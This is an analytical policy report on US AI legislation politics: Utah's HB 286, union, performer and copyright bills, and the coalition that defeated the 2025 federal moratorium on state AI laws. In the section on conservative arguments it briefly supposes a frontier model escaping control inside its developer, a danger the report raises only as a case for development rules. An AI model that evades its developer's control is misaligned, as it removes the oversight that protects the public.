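None of this revived HB 286. The House Speaker, Mike Schultz, told Deseret News (2026) on 2 March that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee the next day, and the session ended on 6 March. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state Senate, but the history kept by Better Utah, a group that tracks state bills, shows that it never left the House. The article may have confused it with a related bill that did die in the Senate.

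Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety advocate, told Axios that the White House memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). The dates make this less certain. Utah Public Radio puts the memo days before the bill was set aside, but Better Utah's history dates the last floor action to 5 February, a week before the memo. Deseret News also reported that Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, had said in January that he wanted a "super light touch" on AI development. The private pressure on Fiefia could have begun before 5 February, so the White House may still have influenced the delay. Most likely the bill was already in trouble and the memo made it much harder to rescue.

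Combining the two subjects helped Fiefia build support, but it also let Schultz praise child protection while rejecting the rest. A separate bill might not have done better. Fiefia's HB 438, which covered only chatbots and had the leadership's backing, passed the House 68 to 1 but then failed in the Senate 12 to 15 on 5 March, according to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

Fiefia defied the White House and still won his Republican primary on 23 June, beating a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. He is now senator-elect. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but Republican legislators elsewhere can cite the result when officials in Washington ask them to drop a bill. In April, Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) described a behind-the-scenes White House campaign to press other Republican-led states over such bills. In Florida,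 the Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but the House Speaker, who shared the White House's view of state AI laws, refused to bring it up.

### The conservative case against regulation

The best-known Republican opponents of AI regulation are Sacks, who has since moved to an advisory position, and Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who championed the moratorium. Sacks argues that regulation would threaten America's lead over China. Cruz compares AI to the early internet, which he thinks flourished in the United States because Washington left it mostly alone while Europe regulated. In September 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that the White House also argues that fifty sets of state laws would burden companies and slow them down.

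Conservatives who want rules accept that the United States is in a race with China but draw different conclusions from it. The evangelical leaders thought the country could win and still be careful, and the signatories of the May letter treated testing as part of national security. Hawks answer most directly, arguing that export controls slow China without weakening safeguards at home. That argument conflicts with the administration's decision to allow the sale of H200 chips. Sacks's argument would be stronger against a licensing system that delayed every new model than against HB 286, which required reports and plans from companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

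The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weak here, because HB 286 used the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. A developer could have reused much of its California plan, although the child protection plan would have been extra work. Supporters of state laws also point out that Congress has discussed AI for years without passing a comprehensive law. The patchwork complaint would be stronger if many states wrote conflicting rules.

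Cullimore objected, on more principled grounds, that states should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. A state could then punish a company whose chatbot harms a child but would not supervise how the company trains its models. This approach works well for chatbots but badly for the theft of model weights, or for a model that escapes control inside the company, because the damage could begin before there is any product to regulate. Conservatives can reasonably stop at rules on use unless they take those dangers seriously, in which case they also need some rules on development.

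The two sides disagree about what parents can do to protect children. Chris Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a Utah group, asks whether a law would "empower or replace parental decision making". Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide after TikTok showed him videos about it, told Deseret News that no parent "can outsmart an algorithm". Both can cite polls. In one, 80% of Utah voters thought monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job. In another, more than 90% supported every part of HB 286. Voters can want parents in charge and still want companies to be required to disclose information.

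Some opponents attack the alliance itself, arguing that Humans First is a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of these opponents consider the movement left-wing. Kremer told Transformer that she hadn't heard of it until a few months earlier and said, "I am not for sale." The center's role in founding the group is documented, but it doesn't affect whether testing frontier models is a good idea.

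By September 2026, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was calling on Congress for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. HB 286 would have given Utah both. Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and argued that the only safeguard needed was a president with a "high IQ" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

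## What do unions, performers and copyright holders want from AI bills?

Unions, performers and copyright holders want different things from AI bills, although reporters often treat them as one camp because all three complain that technology companies profit from other people's work. Unions are mainly concerned with the workplace, performers with digital copies of themselves, and copyright holders with permission, payment and disclosure of training data. Unions and performers also campaigned for SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, even though none of these aims requires such a law.

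### Unions and the workplace

One of the California Federation of Labor Unions' main bills in 2025 was SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about their jobs, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. Newsom vetoed it in October, two weeks after signing SB 53, objecting that its notice rules would cover even harmless tools. Many more companies had a reason to fight SB 7 than SB 53, because SB 7 would have applied to ordinary employers across the state rather than a handful of AI developers.

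The state federation also backed both of Scott Wiener's frontier bills. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors listed the federation as a supporter alongside SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers and UFCW, which represents food and retail workers. The federation was one of three labour bodies on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53's supporters. A union risks little by supporting a frontier bill, since hardly any of its members work for the companies that have to comply. The benefits are also small, although SB 53 gives labour organisations seats on the consortium planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

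The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, is not on the Assembly committee's list for either bill. Its clearest position on AI legislation has been against preemption. In 2025 it opposed the moratorium and, that December, Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Unions had little hope of getting workplace rules from a Republican Congress, so they needed states to be able to pass them. The AFL-CIO's AI agenda, published in October 2025, included collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and copyright protection for creative workers.

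### Performers and their likenesses

Performers have won several laws in California. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two of them at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters. The union says AB 2602 requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses their digital replicas, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died. Newsom signed SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, in October 2025, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*.

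SAG-AFTRA and the record industry also want a federal law, the NO FAKES Act. It would give everyone a right over their voice and visual likeness and let them sue over unauthorised AI replicas. A platform would be liable if it hosted a replica knowing that the person had not consented. S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition behind the bill that includes Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. The bill regulates particular fakes and not the training of models, which helps explain the technology firms' support.

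The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) announced. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz was concerned about free speech, including satire and the AI-generated images that Trump shares.

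Some opponents outside Congress share that concern. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. A platform that fears a lawsuit may well remove a lawful parody. The bill exempts some replicas on free speech grounds, but the exemptions help only if platforms are willing to rely on them.

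### Copyright holders and training data

Copyright holders won a first disclosure law, AB 2013, in 2024. Transparency Coalition (2024) published a letter supporting the bill from a group that included SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and the National Music Publishers Association. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners and whether they bought or licensed it. However, a novelist can't tell from such a summary whether a particular book was in the data.

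AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have answered that question. SAG-AFTRA, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Concept Art Association sponsored it. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. A copyright owner sends a developer proof of identity and the registration numbers of one or more works.
2. The developer searches its training data for them, including cropped, resized or otherwise altered copies.
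3. Within 30 days, the developer sends back a list of the works it found.

Each day of delay after that would have been a separate violation, for which the owner could claim at least $1,000, so a reply 30 days late could have cost $30,000. Bauer-Kahan agreed to give developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue.

Industry groups said the bill was technically infeasible and could expose trade secrets. Supporters had more trouble answering the legal objection, because federal copyright law has overridden equivalent state laws since 1978. *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* (Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura, 2025) reports that Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, told legislators in December 2025 that she and several colleagues expected courts to strike the bill down. Alajaji (2026) raised the same problem in a letter for the Electronic Frontier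 Foundation. Bauer-Kahan disagreed and said the companies would sue over any bill she wrote.

In June 2026 she accepted amendments that she said would "significantly narrow the bill", according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 12 to 0, but the Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August, LegiScan's *CA AB412* shows. CSAC's *Legislative Update* explains that this was the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees that session, so AB 412 was effectively dead. The Judiciary Committee's analysis had marked the bill as having no fiscal effect, which suggests that cost to the state was not the main problem, unless later amendments added some.

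Two bills in Congress have similar aims but avoid the conflict with federal law. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a company to find out whether it had trained on their works, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*. Its Senate backers include Blackburn, Hawley and Schiff, who have all worked on wider AI legislation too (Senator Peter Welch's *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025)). The CLEAR Act, from Schiff and Curtis, would require companies to notify the Copyright Office about their training data. Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) lists the record industry, SAG-AFTRA and two writers' unions among the bill's supporters.

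| Who puts it first | Bill | Main demand | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | SB 7, California | A human role in firing and discipline | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| Performers | AB 2602 and AB 1836, California | Control over digital replicas | Law since 2024 |
| Performers and record labels | NO FAKES Act, Congress | A federal right over voice and likeness | Passed committee; Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor |
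| Copyright holders | AB 2013, California | Public summaries of training data | In force |
| Performers and copyright holders | AB 412, California | Lists of works used, on request | Died in committee in August 2026 |
| Copyright holders | TRAIN Act and CLEAR Act, Congress | Disclosure of copyrighted training data | Not enacted |

Disclosure laws would give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue or to negotiate a licence, but would not by themselves get anyone paid. Payment depends mostly on whether training counts as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Dozens of lawsuits on that question were still pending in June 2026.

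### How performers came to SB 1047

SB 1047 did not cover replicas, copyright or jobs, but SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September 2024 to ask him to sign it. Two women's groups did the same: the National Organization for Women (NOW), which has about 500,000 members, and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps progressive women win office in California. The Verge published all three letters in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024).

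SAG-AFTRA wrote about cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons, but cited its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses to show that it could speak with authority. NOW relied on experts' warnings and argued that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her warned that safeguards would come too late once someone had built the first "independent thinking AI". Both women's groups compared AI with social media, as children's groups did a year later in their letter for SB 53.

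On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter. They thanked Newsom for signing the two replica bills and wrote that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone", not artists. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and 12 members of its national board signed the letter. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* notes that the union was then tracking 18 other AI bills, mainly about entertainment, and that SB 1047 was the first bill it had backed outside its industry.

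Many of the signatories knew Governor Newsom or had helped him. J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Jane Fonda had fought oil drilling with him. Only Newsom's decision still mattered, so these were sensible people to recruit. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* quotes an interview in which he said that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He vetoed the bill five days after the letter. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, NOW compared his reasons to "false arguments" it had heard before.

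It is hard to tell how much of this support was spontaneous. A person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the letter. But the bill's sponsors were also running a campaign for online creators, and their page *Help spread the word!* offered talking points and draft video scripts.

The comedian Adam Conover said that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks. Like many of the children's groups, he seems to have supported a frontier AI bill mainly because he distrusted the companies.

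### A trade or a shared concern?

On 19 September 2024, the president of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, urged Newsom to sign both AB 2013, a training-data bill, and SB 1047, a frontier AI bill. In their letter, published by NAVA (2024), they argued that technology companies had failed to regulate themselves and that both bills would make them more transparent and accountable. They did not mention copyright or any of the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

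Voice actors' support for the safety bill, SB 1047, doesn't seem to have been part of a trade in which safety groups backed the disclosure bill, AB 2013. None of SB 1047's sponsors is named among the groups behind the separate letter for AB 2013 five days later. The copyright holders who signed that letter don't seem to have backed SB 1047 either. The SB 1047 sponsors' summary of their supporters names unions and artists but no record label, publisher or authors' association, although it ends with "and more".

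SAG-AFTRA's timing also makes a trade of support less likely. It wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, a bill outside its industry, before he had signed the replica bills, so it was using some of its influence while its own priorities were still undecided. The artists' letter came after he had signed them, when performers no longer needed help with those bills. SAG-AFTRA could still have hoped for help with later bills, but there is no public record of such an agreement. A shared belief that AI companies are accountable to no one explains the letters better.

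Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047 a day later. The Verge's source said some of the celebrities thought he had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great publicity and then leaning towards vetoing the one they considered most important. Whether or not he planned it, separate bills let a governor please performers while rejecting what their allies wanted.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

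Copyright protects a recording but not the sound of the singer's voice. Someone who uses AI to make a new song in that voice may not have copied any part of a recording, so the singer needs a different right, which in the United States comes mainly from state law. Tennessee, home to Nashville's music industry, had a 1984 law covering names, photographs and likenesses. In March 2024 the state passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act.

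The act extended protection to voices, including simulated ones. It allows lawsuits against companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. The act also lets a record company that has an exclusive contract with an artist sue on the artist's behalf.

A ban on enforcing state AI laws would have put such protections at risk. On 23 May 2025, the day after the House passed this moratorium, 33 organisations opposed it in a letter to Senate leaders, Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included SAG-AFTRA, the stage and film crews' union IATSE, and the AFL-CIO's Department for Professional Employees. The Gospel Music Association and the Christian Music Trade Association also signed, and some Republican offices may have been more receptive to them than to a Hollywood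 union.

The signatories gave two reasons specific to their industries. They said that state deepfake laws protected performers, and that state laws on training data could help creators prove that a company had copied their work. After the Senate removed the moratorium, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America praised Senator Blackburn of Tennessee for her leadership, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*.

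But the music industry accepted in its letter that a uniform federal standard could be useful. It complained that Congress normally sets basic protections before it overrides the states. A strong enough federal right over voices might therefore satisfy the industry, even if the same law stopped states from regulating frontier models. Raw Story reports that negotiators tried in 2026 to combine the NO FAKES Act with preemption and children's safety, though the wider package stalled. Unions have more to lose from such a deal, because a right over voices would not help a warehouse worker managed by software.

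### Conflicts inside the camp

Performers' best-known dispute over AI has been with film studios, not AI companies. Digital replicas of actors were a major obstacle to settling the 2023 actors' strike, which lasted 118 days, and the final contract required studios to get actors' consent for replicas and pay for them. Studios and actors can agree that an outsider shouldn't copy a film star but still disagree about what a studio may do with its own recordings of that star.

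The interests of performers and copyright holders can diverge even on a bill that performers sponsor, such as AB 412. Bauer-Kahan argued that if a model sounds like Scarlett Johansson, "the people that own the copyrights to the movies" should be able to find out why (KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*). Studios usually own those copyrights. An actor who doesn't own the copyright would have had no right to request information under the bill and would have depended on the studio to request it and share the answer.

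Licensing deals divide copyright holders. Universal Music sued the AI music company Udio in 2024, then settled in October 2025 and agreed to develop a licensed service with it. News Corp, which owns newspapers and a book publisher, has licensed its journalism to OpenAI since 2024. A company with such a deal has less reason to want rules that would slow its partner down. It may still support disclosure rules, since they put pressure on unlicensed competitors. AB 412 would have exempted models trained only on licensed copyrighted works. Whether songwriters and journalists receive any of the licensing money depends on their contracts.

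Safety groups have a similar problem with their ally Anthropic. In September 2025, the company supported SB 53 and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors. It had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the case. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. An author could reasonably support SB 53 and still object to appearing with Anthropic at a press conference.

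### The British fight over copyright

In 2025 the UK government was considering letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed instead that companies be required to disclose which works they had used. The Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, tried to add this rule to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. More than 400 artists and others from the creative industries, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, signed a letter supporting the proposal.

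The Lords backed Kidron's amendment by 272 to 125 on 12 May. The elected House of Commons removed it. Support for the artists' position stayed high in the Lords, which passed new versions by large majorities several times before giving way in June. The Lords can usually only delay a bill that the government is determined to pass. The final act required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, but put no disclosure duty on companies.

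AI safety organisations do not appear to have had a visible part in the campaign. Kidron is a prominent campaigner for children's safety online, but the amendment did not address dangerous capabilities or testing, and the British bill did not threaten any law that safety groups had won. American artists and safety groups had a stronger reason to work together in 2025, because the moratorium threatened both the ELVIS Act and state frontier bills.

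## How did rival groups unite to stop the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025, House Republicans added one to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a 940-page tax and spending package that President Trump wanted to sign by 4 July. Overriding state laws without replacing them was unprecedented, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, and the idea got further than many of its supporters expected.

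### From a ban to a condition on money

The House version would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 29 to 24 on 14 May, as IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* reported. House Republicans later exempted laws with criminal penalties. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to remove the whole provision in the Rules Committee. The House passed the package on 22 May, hours after Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley became the first senators to object publicly.

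Senate Republicans planned to pass the package through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule requires everything in such a bill to concern the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws did not. So on 5 June Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of funding from BEAD, a $42.5 billion programme that extends broadband to places without it. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Cruz told Privacy Daily that he had written it this way to improve its chances of passing the Byrd Rule review (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025).

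The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rule, cleared a revised version on the weekend of 21 June but reopened her review a few days later. Cruz said the condition covered only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, but Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the legal research group LawAI, concluded in a memo that a court would most likely read it as covering all the broadband money. On 27 June the parliamentarian allowed the provision as long as the condition applied only to the new fund, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

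By then Cruz's solution had given opponents another argument, because it put rural broadband grants at risk. That could matter even to senators with no interest in AI, and Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) lists the risk as one of the Republicans' main objections.

| Version | Length | States affected | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | All | Laws that ease the use of AI; criminal penalties |
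| Senate, 5 June | 10 years | Those taking BEAD money | Similar |
| Senate, 27 June | 10 years | Those taking money from the new $500 million fund | Laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Blackburn and Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | The same | General laws, including ones on child safety and likenesses, if they don't burden AI too much |

### One demand, many reasons

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did much of the organising. By its own account, in MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, it helped assemble one coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators. It also helped collect over 25,000 petitions from voters and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers on 26 June. Doug Fiefia, who later wrote Utah's HB 286, called a decade "a lifetime in technology" at a virtual event that week, according to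 Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

Other state officials wrote their own letters. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' page *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, although The Verge counted 37. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. The 17 included Bill Lee, the governor of Blackburn's home state.

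State politicians could reach senators who would have ignored a safety organisation. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wrote to both of her state's Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Cornyn. Cornyn told The Texas Tribune that he was concerned about what would happen to a new Texas AI law (*Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2025). Rand Paul of Kentucky disliked the federal government telling states what to do "on any issue", so he needed little persuading about AI. Katie Britt of Alabama was undecided. She worried about losing the AI race to China, which the moratorium's supporters used as their main argument.

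The Alliance for Secure AI used past warnings about AI from Republican politicians, including Cruz, in advertisements it prepared for conservative audiences. Labour and religious groups added to the pressure. CalMatters lists the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the moratorium's opponents.

These groups could oppose the moratorium for different reasons because they all wanted Congress to delete the same section and didn't have to agree on a replacement. The amendment that eventually removed it read simply, "Strike section 40012." The moratorium's opponents also disagreed about the rest of the package. The Republican governors praised the bill as a whole, while Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted senators to fight the rest of "this big ugly budget bill". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the moratorium "stupid on policy", but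 he told Privacy Daily he was "never part of a group with Josh Hawley" when asked whether the two were working together to remove it.

After the vote, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, described the limits of this kind of agreement. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said in an interview quoted in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*.

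### The compromise of 29 June

Blackburn had been the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic, so Cruz negotiated with her. On Sunday 29 June they agreed to cut it to five years and protect some state laws on children and artists. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

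Under the text, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full, a state law that imposed requirements on AI had to be "generally applicable" and deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The text listed laws on child online safety and on the protection of a person's voice or likeness as examples that could qualify, but these still had to meet both conditions.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act could have failed either test, because its rule against voice-copying tools targets a particular technology and a company selling such a tool could argue that the burden was disproportionate. Laws on children's chatbots had the same problem. The coalition of more than 130 groups argued that many recent state laws "burden AI systems by design", because legislators had written them in response to problems that AI created. Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are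 Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which Democrats published on 30 June.

Some partners would have objected even if the exemptions had worked. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union complained that states still couldn't protect workers from automation, and a road safety group worried about rules for self-driving cars. Frontier-safety groups would have gained nothing from the exemptions, because the examples did not include laws on catastrophic risk, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act set rules specifically for AI developers.

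A state could have avoided the freeze by refusing the new money, which averaged less than $10 million per state. California might well have done that. But if a state accepted the new money and then broke the condition, the text let federal officials take back "grant funds awarded" to it, without clearly limiting this to the new fund. A state that needed its earlier broadband grant would have had to take seriously the risk of losing that too.

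### Why did Blackburn withdraw?

Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge, July 2025) gives the most detailed account of the next day. At 8am on Monday 30 June, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show. Davis, who thought the compromise was worse than the original, used the hour to tell listeners to call their senators. He later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon phoned Blackburn that morning and told her his audience would support her if she backed out. At about 6pm he announced on air that she had done so. She confirmed it two hours later, and at 9pm she filed an amendment to remove the provision, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.

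Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also said the two men's account was basically right. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Bannon's early announcement is good evidence that he was in direct contact with her, but not that he changed her mind. He and Davis also had an obvious interest in taking credit.

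Transformer gives more weight to the text. Late on Sunday, LawAI published an analysis that found the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted, and on Monday several advocacy groups passed it on to Senate leaders. ARI warned that the ELVIS Act was still at risk. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new language without consulting it. Blackburn had supported these groups' causes for years and had tried to protect the laws they were worried about in the negotiations.

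Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse. In his floor speech he listed the Chinese government, Gavin Newsom, the mayor of Los Angeles, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, a teachers' union leader, and transgender and "radical leftwing groups". Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed it. Cruz was right that outside groups had worked against the deal. But his list doesn't explain what changed between Sunday and Monday, because a conservative senator from Tennessee was unlikely to abandon the deal to please Newsom.

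Blackburn's explanation fits best with the warnings about loopholes. In her statement on Monday evening, she said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", a phrase that covers three parts of the coalition. On the Senate floor, she cited "problems with the language" and the concerns of governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members. She may also have had reasons she didn't give publicly, and she would have had little to gain from crediting a podcast host.

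The most likely explanation is that the loophole gave Blackburn a reason to reject a compromise she had just accepted, and Bannon's support made it easier for her to break with Cruz and oppose a deal that Trump reportedly liked. Davis complained that the new version was worse than the old one, and the Consumer Federation of America, a group far from his politics, said the same thing that day. It isn't clear whether Davis had seen LawAI's analysis. If he had, the safety groups' legal work and the populists' phone calls were parts of the same effort.

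### How many Republicans were opposed?

Shortly after 4am on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) describes the deleted text as a five-year freeze, but Cruz had withdrawn that compromise moments earlier, so the senators were voting on his previous, ten-year version.

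Cruz had suggested approving the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He said that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Everyone knew the result by then, so Republicans who still favoured the moratorium would only have annoyed voters and governors by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium.

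Even the single vote on the other side, from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, is hard to interpret. Tillis opposed Trump's wider package and had just announced his retirement. According to the blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he was voting against every amendment on principle.

Republicans' earlier positions give a better estimate. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who sat with the Democrats. If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, four Republicans would make a majority. On 27 June The Texas Tribune named exactly four firm opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Once Blackburn had agreed to the compromise, the other three would have produced at most a 50–50 tie, and an amendment fails on a tie. That helps explain why lobbyists thought on Monday morning that they had won.

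After Blackburn withdrew, Susan Collins of Maine cosponsored her amendment. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska did too, although the official record doesn't give the hour. That makes five or six Republicans with a documented position before the vote, enough to win 52–48 or 53–47. The real number was probably somewhat higher, since Cornyn had doubts and others may have kept theirs private. No good evidence shows that it was close to 52, the number of Republicans who voted to remove the provision.

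Blackburn's decision may therefore have decided the outcome. Collins joined only after Blackburn changed sides, but might have opposed the compromise anyway. Trump's silence also mattered. Cruz said that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and supporters of the moratorium hoped for a public endorsement during the night. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Trump did not give an endorsement, so Republican senators could vote against the provision without openly defying him.

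The moratorium was also vulnerable because Republicans had attached it to another bill. Their leaders could lose only three votes on that bill in the Senate, and Marjorie Taylor Greene was threatening to vote against it in the House if the moratorium stayed in. Deleting one section was a small concession to protect a bill they badly wanted. The bill then passed the Senate on Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote.

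AI safety organisations wanted the moratorium defeated, but it was largely other groups' arguments that defeated it. Transformer credits the campaigning of Encode, ARI and LawAI, yet argues that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. This is a guess, but Blackburn's conduct supports it. She had accepted a compromise that left frontier-safety laws exposed to the moratorium, and withdrew her support when she learned that it might not protect children and artists.

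Children's groups also suffered a setback. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the Kids Online Safety Act by abandoning her deal with Cruz (*What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy*, 2025). But a Senate committee approved the act 13 months later.

### The attempts of late 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so it is another way to enact a provision that might not pass alone. This time, Trump openly asked Congress to block state AI laws.

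Many of the same opponents came back. On 25 November a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia warned congressional leaders of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) describes their letter's focus on scams, chatbots that harm mental health and inappropriate conversations with children. The next day, House members opposed both the defence-bill plan and a proposed executive order in a letter published by Matsui (2025), a California Democrat.

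UnHerd (2025) again reported Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Newsom and Sanders on the same side, along with Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Blackburn and Johnson still defended state laws, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules*. The core of the summer's coalition had returned, although these lists of prominent opponents don't show how many of the 130 advocacy groups came back.

Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill despite Trump's open support for preemption, which gave the coalition a second win. But this win is weaker evidence of a Republican revolt than the fight in June. Unlike the budget package, the defence bill needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked it by themselves.

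Trump then signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. In November he had threatened to sue states that passed AI laws and to withhold their federal money. The AFL-CIO and others opposed the order, but it needed no vote in Congress, so opponents could not stop it by winning over four Republican senators. Like the June compromise, the order made an exception for child safety, but the exception protected less than it seemed to, since the White House still opposed Utah's HB 286 two months later.

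## Why is it harder to agree on a federal AI law than to block one?

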